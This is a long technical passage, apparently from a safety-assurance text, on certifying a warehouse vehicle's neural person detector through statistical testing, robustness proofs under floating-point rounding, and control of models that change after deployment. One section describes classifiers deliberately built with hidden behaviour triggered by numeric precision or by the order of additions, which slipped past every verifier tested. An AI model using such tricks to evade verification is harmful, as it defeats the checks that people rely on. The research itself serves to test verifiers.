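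Several experiments support this use. In *Cluster Paths* (2025), saliency maps and two other methods all revealed that a network was relying on coloured patches in its training images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages heatmaps over meaningful regions of many images, which exposed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) goes further by suppressing the suspicious concepts inside the network. On two standard datasets, this substantially improved accuracy for the group of images the network had classified worst, without retraining.

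But these experiments relied largely on shortcuts that researchers had planted or already knew about, and finding a known shortcut does not show that a network has no others. A heatmap also describes only one answer to one image, and it can't highlight a vest that is missing from the picture. The assessor needs a claim about every scene in the operational design domain, most of which nobody has photographed. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge progress in linking concepts to clusters of neurons but consider it well short of the understanding that assurance requires.

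### What failure-free hours can show

Without that understanding, much of the evidence has to come from running the detector. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, described a simple model for this. Let each input have the same small probability $p$ of causing a dangerous failure, and let $K$ inputs arrive per hour. The failure rate is then $\lambda = Kp$, and the probability of no failure in $n$ hours is

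$$(1-p)^{Kn} \approx e^{-\lambda n}.$$

If $n$ hours pass without a failure, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a good result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three thousand failure-free hours therefore support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than the bound, a test this long would reveal at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true. If one failure does occur, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

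The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant and that failures are independent. It counts 1,000 vehicles running for one hour the same as one vehicle running for 1,000 hours, but only the single vehicle would reveal a fault that builds up over several days. The mix of scenes in the test also has to match the mix in operation, because hours in an empty aisle reveal little about how the detector responds to people.

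Someone must also notice every failure. If the detector misses a person who happens to step aside, the log may show nothing unusual. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these conditions demanding even for a target as modest as one failure in 1,000 uses.

### Fifteen years of the whole fleet

In the hypothetical fleet, 1,000 vehicles running 2,000 hours a year accumulate 2 million hours. To support a rate of $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures an hour, the operator needs

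$$\frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 3 \times 10^7 \text{ hours}, \qquad \frac{3 \times 10^7}{2 \times 10^6} = 15 \text{ years}$$

without a single dangerous failure. If the two board types differ too much to pool their evidence, each has only 500 vehicles and needs 30 years.

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours | Both board types pooled | Each board type separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 30 hours per vehicle | 60 hours per vehicle |
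| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 300 hours per vehicle | 600 hours per vehicle |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 15 years | 30 years |

Pooling is easiest to justify if the boards form one equivalence class, meet their deadlines and use the same camera. Even small differences can be a problem at these rates. In the earlier bench estimate, the two boards disagreed on up to one image in ten million. At 36,000 images an hour, that is up to 0.0036 disagreements per vehicle-hour, or 36,000 times the target rate. Most would probably be harmless, since the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, but the engineer has to show this before pooling the evidence.

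The table also shows why engineers often add a separate protective device. If the device justifies relaxing the detector's target from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$, the test takes 30 hours per vehicle.

### Why very low rates stay out of reach

Aviation requirements are stricter still. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. On average, an engineer would wait more than a million years to see a failure when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

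Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from the observer's beliefs. For someone who knows nothing else about the system, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ after $t_0$ failure-free hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. After a first year without a dangerous failure, such an observer should give the fleet only an even chance of getting through the second year without one.

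Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less over time, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Prior knowledge can shorten the test. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor who is already 95% confident that a system has no faults can expect about ten times as many failure-free hours as the test contained. The operator could start with enough evidence for the first year and use that year's experience as evidence for the next. A test of 200,000 hours, or 200 hours per vehicle, would be enough for the fleet's first 2 million hours. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to this approach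 when it relies on testing alone and warns that it exposes early users to more risk.

Engineers gain this confidence in conventional software by understanding its design, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for neural networks. After learning about the white coat, nobody could be 95% confident that the hypothetical detector has no faults.

### Any change reopens the question

The $3/n$ bound applies only to the item that ran for those $n$ hours. Suppose that, after ten years without a failure, engineers retrain the detector to recognise people in white coats. Retraining can shift every weight, so the detector might start to miss people in dark coats. Adelard warns that such changes affect behaviour across all inputs and require repeating all tests.

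Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software, where a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. The earlier hours are still informative if engineers can show that the new detector behaves like the old one wherever it matters. Repeating the old tests isn't enough to show this, because it can't reveal new failures outside them. The same applies to a new quantization, compiler or board, even though the training data stays the same.

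### Testing rare scenes on purpose

Most operating hours contain nothing difficult, so engineers can save time by testing difficult scenes directly. If scenes of type $i$ occur $r_i$ times an hour and the detector fails dangerously in a share $p_i$ of them, the overall failure rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_i r_i p_i.$$

Suppose a vehicle in the invented fleet encounters a kneeling person once in 1,000 hours. To keep failures in this scene below $10^{-7}$ an hour, the detector can fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. Supporting that claim takes 30,000 encounters without a failure. The whole fleet would need 15 years to meet that many by chance, but engineers could stage them in 500 hours at one a minute.

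This saving depends on a complete list of scene types and good estimates of how often each occurs. The staged encounters also have to vary as much as real ones, since 30,000 repetitions with the same person in the same aisle would provide little more evidence than one. Finally, the target has to be divided among the scene types, so if ten equally frequent types each get a tenth of it, each needs 300,000 encounters.

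Simulation makes it practical to run so many tests, but the results are reliable only if the detector fails on rendered images whenever it would fail on real ones. In the phone experiments by Cidon and colleagues, changing only the image-processing software could change many of the model's answers. A simulator that omits the production camera's processing may therefore test a different system from the one deployed. Engineers can check the simulated results by recreating a sample of the scenes in a real warehouse, including some that the detector failed.

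To make a data-coverage argument, developers divide the operational design domain into combinations of conditions and check that the data includes each one. Five lighting levels, six clothing colours, four postures and five distances give 600 combinations. The argument assumes that these are the conditions that matter and that the detector behaves similarly within each combination. The check would miss the white-coat fault, for example, if the conditions included clothing colour but not the colour of the shelves behind the person.

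### EASA's work with Daedalean

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, have worked out how to build such arguments into development. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes their second joint project, which used a camera system that detects other aircraft. The first project used a system that guides landings.

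Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. The projects extended this to a W by adding a second descent and ascent for data and training. Engineers first derive requirements for the data from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. They train candidate models, choose one and evaluate it on test data that was not used to choose it. Then they convert the model for the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not degraded its performance. Finally, an independent check establishes whether the data was complete, meaning that it covered all the required conditions, and representative, meaning that it reflected how often those conditions occur.

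The test data has to stay separate from model development. If a team tries 100 models on it and keeps the best, that model's score will partly reflect luck. Cima and colleagues warn that such uncontrolled comparisons can invalidate the performance guarantee. Checking the model after conversion is just as important, because quantization can change its answers, as it did in the ARM study.

EASA drew on this work for its first guidance on machine learning that assists humans, and opened that guidance for consultation in April 2021. Daedalean had a commercial interest in the outcome. The report states that it creates no expectations about future certification.

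The W-shaped process makes engineers more likely to notice a gap in the data, but it doesn't measure how often the finished detector fails. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence in a new product a process's past successes can justify. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past projects and the assessor has no other information, the estimated probability that it will succeed again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, this is 11/12, so there is about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. Even those ten successes would be hard to establish for a target of $10^{-7}$, since each product would need its own 30 million failure-free hours.

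## Verifying the network as it runs on the device

A test checks one image at a time, while a formal proof can cover every image in a region. Most such proofs describe an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. The vehicles run a rounded version, so an assessor has to find out which version a proof covers.

### What a robustness proof states

Let $N(x)$ be the list of scores that a network gives for an input $x$, and let $\arg\max N(x)$ be the answer with the highest score. The network is robust at $x$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ if

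$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon: \quad \arg\max N(x') = \arg\max N(x).$$

The distance can be either the largest change in any single number or the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Testing can't establish this. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour image can go up by one step, go down by one step or stay the same, the number of possible images has more than 71,000 digits. A program called a verifier, or certifier, instead calculates limits on the scores across the whole region. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true case. An incomplete verifier sometimes fails to certify a robust network, which is inconvenient, but an unsound one can certify a network that is not robust.

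### Two bounds worked by hand

Consider a tiny network with two inputs:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad m = h_1 - h_2.$$

The output $m$ is the margin of "person" over "no person", so the answer is "person" when $m$ is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.2), $h_1$ is 0.8, $h_2$ is 0.4 and the margin is 0.4.

**Interval bounds** follow the lowest and highest possible value of every number through the network. If each input can change by up to 0.05, $x_1$ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and $x_2$ between 0.15 and 0.25. Then $h_1$ is at least 0.70 and $h_2$ is at most 0.50, so the margin is at least 0.20 and the answer can't change.

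If each input can move by 0.12, $h_1$ is at least 0.56 and $h_2$ is at most 0.64. The lower bound on the margin is now −0.08, so the proof fails. The answer still can't change, because both hidden values stay positive and the margin simplifies to $2x_2$, which is at least 0.16. The interval method can't show this because it uses a low $x_1$ for one hidden value and a high $x_1$ for the other. Zonotopes, a more elaborate kind of bound, track such shared inputs but require more computation.

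**Lipschitz bounds** limit how fast the margin can change. If the inputs change by $a$ and $b$, the two sums change by $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the combined size of those changes is

$$\sqrt{(a+b)^2 + (a-b)^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}.$$

ReLU cannot enlarge a change, and the final subtraction enlarges it by at most another factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The margin therefore changes by at most $L = 2$ times the Euclidean distance between two inputs. The answer is safe if

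$$m(x) > L\varepsilon, \quad \text{here } 0.4 > 2\varepsilon,$$

which holds for any distance below 0.2. When each input moves by 0.12, the total distance is about 0.17, so this check succeeds where the intervals failed. In deeper networks the bound is usually too cautious, because it assumes that every layer enlarges the change as much as it can. Its advantage is speed. Once $L$ is known, each image needs only a comparison of its margins with $L\varepsilon$.

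### A correct proof about the wrong network

These calculations treat addition as exact. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier's result can hold for the exact network but not for the one on the device. They define the network's outputs as margins, which must not be negative. Let $f(x)$ be the exact outputs, and let $r_E(x)$ be the set of outputs the device could produce for $x$ in its execution environment $E$. The set has more than one member if the order of additions can vary between runs.

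- A verifier is **theoretically sound** if, whenever it reports a proof, $f(x') \ge 0$ for every $x'$ in the region.
- It is **practically sound** if, whenever it reports a proof, $z \ge 0$ for every $x'$ in the region that the device can represent and every $z$ in $r_E(x')$.

Their argument centers on the sum of 16,777,216 and two ones, which in FP32 depends on the order of additions. A verifier that adds the ones first gets an interval that contains only the exact total, 16,777,218. A device that starts with the large number gets 16,777,216, which lies outside the interval. Any network that contains such sums has the same problem.

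Choosing a cautious order doesn't solve this. Small numbers tend to disappear when the largest number is added first, but that order doesn't always give the lowest result. For example, if 16,777,216 is added first, followed by three copies of 1.25, each 1.25 rounds up to 2 and the total is 16,777,222. Adding the small numbers first gives 16,777,220. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general, but they have not proved it.

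Interval bounds become practically sound if the verifier follows the device's own order of operations, precision and rounding rules. That favours static code with a fixed sequence of operations over a GPU that picks its kernels at start-up. Where the vendor doesn't publish the order, FPRev may help. *TAO* (2025) mentions it as a tool that works out a platform's order of additions from its behaviour.

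To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that it worked normally in some environments and gave wrong answers in others. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run on a GPU, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

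The researchers ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. One network had hidden behaviour triggered by precision, and every verifier missed it. Three other networks had hidden behaviour triggered by the order of additions. All the verifiers caught it in the easiest of the three, half caught it in the middle one, and none caught it in the hardest. The researchers attributed the detections in the middle network to luck.

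However, each verifier faced a network that misbehaved only at a precision other than the verifier's own, and a careful engineer could avoid that mismatch. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should still catch it, because it is very hard to list every order that a complex system might use.

### Adding rounding to the bound

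Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether rounding also breaks proofs for ordinary networks. Murray started from an earlier certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which applies the Lipschitz check in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. That proof assumes that the network calculates with real numbers too.

Murray used an attack algorithm to search around every certified test image for three image classifiers. It searched within the distance normally used for each model for an image that the FP32 network labelled differently, and found none. Murray did find false certificates for all three models when he constructed inputs very close to a decision boundary, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

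Murray then altered the model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The alteration almost cancels out in exact arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the standard distance of 0.3 that got a different label. After similar alterations to other models, the search found 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. There may be more, because the search can miss some.

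The remedy is to subtract an allowance for rounding from the margin. If $\hat m(x)$ is the margin that the device calculates, the new check is

$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - (E_x + E_\text{region}) > 0.$$

$E_x$ bounds how far rounding can move the margin at the original input, and $E_\text{region}$ bounds how far it can move the margin at any other input in the region. In the tiny network with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, subtracting $L\varepsilon = 0.2$ from the margin of 0.4 leaves 0.2, so the proof holds as long as $E_x + E_\text{region} < 0.2$.

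Murray calculates the allowances layer by layer. Each layer can enlarge the error it receives by at most a known factor, and it adds some rounding error of its own. For a sum of $n$ products in FP32, the new error is at most about $n/2^{24}$ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of additions. In the example with 16,777,216 and two ones, $n$ is 3 and the allowance is about 3, which covers the missing 2. The method also checks that no number can grow too large for the format.

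The allowance means that fewer inputs pass. Part of the loss can be recovered before release by running the same model in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the FP32 results really deviate:

| Test data | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, with rounding allowance | Certified, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
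| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

Murray traces the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the inputs. The size of the network does not explain it, because the 62-class EMNIST model has the same architecture and lost only 1.2 percentage points. Rounding errors grow with the overall magnitude of the image, and that magnitude is 207 times the tested distance for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST model. A vehicle camera produces far more numbers per image than the 3,072 in CIFAR-10, so the loss could well be greater for its images.

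The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of up to about three minutes per model. It rejected every false certificate the searches found, and it certified nothing at the standard distances for the altered models.

Murray's certifier handles only dense networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Convolutions probably fit the theory, but Murray has not implemented them. The theory assumes standard rounding, but some runtimes replace extremely small numbers with zero, and some accelerators fuse operations or round differently. In FP16, which most neural accelerators use, the method certifies nothing. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics but not the certifier's roughly 2,000 lines of Python, so a programming error could still produce a false certificate.

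### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to analyse the code that runs. SoftSign, an activation function, divides $x$ by $1 + |x|$, and in exact arithmetic its output never falls as $x$ rises. In FP32, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A tool can find this drop by analysing the C code under the rules of FP32, but not by assuming exact arithmetic.

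In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight such tools on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest.

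CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. Another tool, PeSCo, made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten faulty programs safe. ESBMC, which all the researchers help to develop, got 162 right and none wrong. It solved 72 of the 86 programs containing a single layer, but only 6 of the 96 containing a network trained to follow a curve. ESBMC's progress has been uneven. The 2025 version solved 231 programs and got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

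This approach needs the complete source code, the number formats and the exact behaviour of the maths library. The compiler must also preserve the operations in the source, since a fused instruction would change the rounding. An engineer could supply most of this for C code from a generator such as ACETONE, but a person detector would be far too large for these tools.

### Fixed-point networks

A fixed-point network stores its numbers as integers scaled by a power of two. With eight bits, six of them for the fraction, values run from 0 to about 3.98 in steps of 1/64, and a value of 5 becomes 3.98. More fractional bits would give finer steps but a smaller range. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) describes this trade-off and the risk of overflow. Integer sums don't depend on the order of additions unless they overflow, so the verifier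 mainly needs to know the bit widths, the rounding rule and how out-of-range values are handled.

Exact proofs are still hard to compute. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verifying a network with a fixed number of bits is NP-complete, as it is with exact numbers. In practice, the time known exact methods need can grow very quickly with the size of the network, because each ReLU unit may be on or off. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports an exact method that scaled better than its predecessors on image-processing networks.

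Approximate bounds are faster to compute. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) use zonotopes to bound how far a fixed-point network can deviate from the original for any input in a given region. They tested ten networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Their tighter method took less than a second on average. Its bounds had an average width of 1.4 when each input could move by about 0.012, compared with 8.5 for an earlier method. When each input could move by about 0.1, the average width rose to 706, compared with 435 for the earlier method. The bounds therefore loosen quickly as the region grows, even for networks this small.

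An engineer can't assume these results apply to every INT8 model, because many INT8 runtimes use floating-point scales between layers, and a proof has to model those conversions too.

| Approach | What it must know about the device | What it can handle now |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz check with rounding allowance | Number format and standard rounding, but not the order of additions | Dense networks, tested with up to 12 hidden layers of up to 512 neurons, or five of 1,024 |
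| Analysis of the C program | Source code, number formats, mathematical library and compiler behaviour | Mostly single functions, single layers and very small networks |
| Zonotope bounds for fixed-point networks | Bit widths, rounding rule and limits on values | Tested with 300 hidden neurons, in small regions |

By comparison, Manino and colleagues note that the best verifiers for idealised networks can handle more than a million neurons. An engineer with a large detector therefore has to choose between a proof about an idealised version of the network and a proof about only a small part of the network as it runs on the device.

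### Is rounding too small to matter?

For an ordinary FP32 network, verifying the idealised network is often a good guide to how the deployed one behaves. Murray found no false certificates at standard distances in the unaltered models, and Schlögl and colleagues found that natural images rarely changed label between processors. Manino and colleagues took 208 cases in which verifiers for idealised networks had found an input that violated a safety property, and ran those inputs through C versions of the networks. The violation disappeared in only two. However, they had no comparable way to check the cases that the verifiers had declared safe, which are the ones that matter for a proof.

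The argument is weaker for FP16, where Murray found false certificates at distances between about 0.0004 and 0.009. Changing one pixel value by the smallest step an 8-bit camera records is a distance of about 0.004, so the errors are no longer negligible compared with real changes in an image. The inputs were specially constructed, however, so this does not show that a camera would often produce them.

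It also fails when the engineer can't confirm where the model came from. The altered MNIST network was nearly as accurate as the original, and a certifier that assumes real-number arithmetic could not distinguish the two.

For an FP32 detector that the fleet's operator trained itself, missing a scene like the invented white-coat example is probably much more dangerous than rounding. The assessor should still ask for a calculated limit on the rounding error, because neither the model's accuracy nor a real-number certificate shows how large that error is.

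### What even a sound proof leaves out

Robustness means the answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. On the particle-physics data, Murray's network classified 71.9% of inputs correctly, yet the real-number check certified 82.9%. About a fifth of all inputs were certified but misclassified. If the hypothetical detector misses the person in the white coat, a sound proof might show that it also misses that person in every slightly noisier version of the image.

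The regions are also tiny compared with the changes in a real scene. The standard distance for MNIST is 0.3, while turning one pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of 1. A person taking one step or a lamp going out changes thousands of pixels. Such a proof covers faint noise around the images someone has checked, but not the same person in a new posture.

Proofs can also cover other properties. In general, they show that every input in one set leads to an output in another. This works well when the inputs are physical measurements. For the helicopter weight estimator, engineers could specify ranges of flight measurements and require the estimate to stay within set limits. For a camera-based person detector, they would need a mathematical description of every image that contains a person. Nobody has one, which is why developers train the detector from examples.

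Even with a perfect description, the proof would cover only the calculation from pixels to scores. If dirt on the lens hides the person, the detector can process the image exactly as proved and the vehicle can still fail to stop.

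## Controlling models that change after deployment

A test result or a proof applies to one set of parameters. If the parameters change after release, someone has to check whether the changed model is still fit for the job. Who can do this depends on where the change happens.

With central retraining, the developer trains a new model in a data centre and sends it to every device. With federated learning, each device trains on its own data and sends only its parameter changes to a server, which averages them and returns one shared model. With on-device learning, each device changes its own parameters and keeps the result, so 1,000 devices can end up with 1,000 different models.

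| Kind of change | Who can test the new model before it acts |
|---|---|
| Central retraining | The developer, with the full test data, staged scenes and the real boards |
| Federated learning | The server's operator, who can test the shared model but cannot inspect the data behind it |
| On-device learning | Usually only the device itself, with whatever test cases it can store |

A device could send its new parameters to the developer and wait for approval, but this requires a connection and a team that can assess every device's model. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa et al., 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning in microcontroller-class devices. It lists the lack of validation before use in the field as one of three basic constraints, along with scarce labels and tight limits on memory and computation.

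### Two training runs give two different models

Central retraining is the easiest kind of change to test, but it can affect more than the developer intended. For example, retraining the invented fleet's detector to find people in white coats could also change its outputs on unrelated images.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, showed that a tiny change to one weight can make two training runs diverge. They trained a small image classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed, but changed a single weight by the smallest step FP32 allows before the second run. After three passes through the training data, the two models' accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points, though they ended at 90.0% and 90.12%. When they repeated the one-bit change across 100 runs, pairs of models disagreed on an average of 10.6% of test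 images. Varying all the usual sources of randomness together gave almost the same figure, 10.7%.

Some of these disagreements are negative flips, which *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines as cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Let $n$ be the share of negative flips and $p$ the share of cases that only the new model gets right. If both models are equally accurate, $n = p$, and since the models disagree on all these cases,

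$$n + p \le 10.6\%, \quad \text{so} \quad n \le 5.3\%.$$

When two equally accurate models disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them must be right, so exactly half of their disagreements are negative flips. If a retrained person detector were as accurate as the old one but disagreed with it on one image in 10,000, the hypothetical fleet would get 3.6 million images a year wrong that the old detector would have gotten right.

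Linear models gave the same answers on every test image after a one-bit change, but adding one hidden layer was enough to make the runs diverge.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also found that changing one weight early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge. The effect faded quickly if they made the change later. Summers and Dinneen had found that models varied almost as much when randomness began only after 50 of 500 passes. The results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen left the randomness on for the rest of training, while Kwok and colleagues made one change and then trained both copies identically.

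Networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable. A developer who trains the released detector a little further will therefore probably preserve more of its answers than one who starts from random weights. However, stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pre-training reduced it for some language models.

New training data adds to the variation. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) retrained models on random resamples of nine chemistry datasets. Depending on the dataset, two retrained models differed in accuracy by an average of only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but disagreed on 8% to 22% of individual predictions. Averaging the answers of several models reduces this disagreement. In Summers and Dinneen's tests, groups of ten models disagreed with one another on only 2.9% of images, but a device would have to run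 all ten. A precaution that requires less computation is to compare the old and new models case by case and examine every negative flip that involves a person.

### One update on a device

A vehicle that learns on its own has to update its model's weights using images from its camera. Pavan and colleagues describe the usual sequence. The device first reduces each input to a short list of numbers, called features, often with a pre-trained network that stays frozen. It then stores selected examples in a buffer. When the buffer fills or another condition is met, such as a drop in accuracy, a learning routine uses the stored examples to update the model.

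Training examples normally need labels, but a deployed device may have nobody to supply them. Some devices ask the user for a few labelled examples, such as recordings of a new voice command. Others ask the user to perform gestures in a set order, which provides the label for each recording. A second sensor can also supply labels, as in experiments where small drones learned to estimate a person's pose. If none of these is available, the device may train on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels.

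A much simplified detector shows how two identical copies separate. It uses two features, the visible share of an orange vest, $x_1$, and the visible share of a human outline, $x_2$. Its score is

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

both weights start at 0.5, and the vehicle stops if the score is at least 0.5. After an image with the correct answer $y$ (1 for a person, 0 for no person), each weight changes by

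$$\Delta w_i = 0.4\,(y - s)\,x_i.$$

Vehicle A encounters a person behind a shelf with only the vest visible, so $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $y = 1$. The score is 0.5, and $w_1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Vehicle B sees an empty vest on a hook. The features are the same but $y = 0$, so $w_1$ falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

Both vehicles then meet a person whose vest is fully visible but whose outline is mostly hidden, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.2$. With the original detector, either vehicle would have scored this image 0.6 and stopped. Vehicle A now scores it 0.8 and stops, while Vehicle B scores it 0.4 and drives on. Both labels were correct and both boards did the same arithmetic, so bit-identical hardware could not have prevented the divergence.

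If vehicle B now trains on its own answer, "no person", its weights become 0.14 and 0.468. Its score for the same image falls to 0.23, which means it is now more confident in its mistake.

### How much of the network to train

Full training changes every weight. It usually relies on backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to find how each weight contributed to it. The device must therefore store each layer's intermediate results and a gradient for every weight. Adam, a common training method, also stores two running averages per weight. In FP32, each weight, its gradient and its two averages take 16 bytes in total, so a network with 11.2 million weights needs about 179 MB before counting intermediate results.

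Very small networks can be trained entirely on a microcontroller. In *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller*, Ellis (2026) trained all 20,595 parameters of an image classifier on a board that costs 15 to 40 dollars and has 8 MB of external memory. Training took about nine minutes for three classes with roughly 30 images each. Ellis built the system for teaching and simple products. In the survey by Pavan and colleagues, none of the real-world applications that learn once from a collected batch of data trained a whole network on the device.

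Training only the last layer is much cheaper. A last layer that turns 512 features into two scores has 1,026 parameters and needs about 16 kB for Adam's numbers. Piechocki, Capotondi and Kraft (2026), in *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator*, ran the frozen part of each network in INT8 on a Hailo-8L accelerator and trained the last layer in FP32 on a Raspberry Pi 5. With ResNet18, this took 6 milliseconds per image, compared with 93 on the Raspberry Pi alone, and used about a fourteenth of the energy. How well the last layer learned depended on how well the frozen part survived quantization:

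| Frozen network | Test accuracy, FP32 on the CPU | Test accuracy, INT8 on the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| EfficientNet-Lite 4 | 58.5% | 60.2% |
| MobileNetV3 Large | 68.3% | 55.5% |
| FastViT-SA12 | 71.2% | 50.2% |

These figures are for a dataset with 100 classes, with the best of the correction methods tested. On an easier dataset of cat and dog breeds, the largest loss was about 8 points.

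A device can also adapt only its normalization values. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which shift and scale each channel of a layer's output to a standard mean and spread. Dim light or a noisy sensor can change the channels' means and spreads, and correcting for this can recover much of the lost accuracy. But converting a network to INT8 usually merges these layers into the preceding convolutions, which leaves no separate normalization values to adjust.

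Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, restore the correction on the converted model. The device stores each channel's normal mean $\beta$ and spread $|\gamma|$, keeps running estimates $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma$ of the current ones, and replaces each value $x$ by

$$\hat x = \frac{x - \bar\mu}{\bar\sigma}\,|\gamma| + \beta.$$

Suppose a channel normally has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, but in dim light it has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.5. A value of 1.7 is then one spread above the current mean, so the device replaces it with 3.

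On heavily distorted images, the method raised a small classifier's accuracy by 20.9 percentage points, from 50.4%. Adjusting 3 of 21 layers gave 93% of the benefit. On an ESP32-S3 microcontroller, the method needed about 6 kB of working memory and 6 kB of flash storage. It added 21.9 milliseconds and used 6.8% as much energy as running the model.

The correction runs in FP32, so it reintroduces the rounding differences that integer arithmetic removes. It also cannot distinguish a change in the sensor from a change in the scene. After an hour in an empty aisle, a vehicle may adjust its channels to the empty scene, though Rehan and colleagues did not test this.

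Changing only a few values does not always save memory. TENT, an older method, also adjusts only normalization values, but it uses backpropagation to make the model's answers more confident. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) compared methods on a Jetson Orin Nano Super with 7.3 GiB of memory. With a batch of 64 images, methods without backpropagation peaked at 1.6 to 1.75 GB, while all four methods that used it did not fit in memory. Retrying TENT with 32 images reset the board. On a vehicle, a failed update could therefore stop the detector.

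### Forgetting and collapse

A model that trains only on recent data can get worse at what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a vehicle's model trains through the winter in a cold store where everyone wears padded suits, it may become worse at detecting people in shirts. In the survey by Pavan and colleagues, every system designed to add knowledge without forgetting kept some record of earlier data, such as old examples, compressed features or synthetic images. This record is often the largest item in the memory budget, yet many papers leave it out of their memory figures.

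Training on pseudo-labels can also amplify small errors until the model gives the same few answers to almost every input, a failure known as model collapse. In 2023, a method called RDumb outperformed more elaborate ones by resetting the whole model to its original weights at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 steps.

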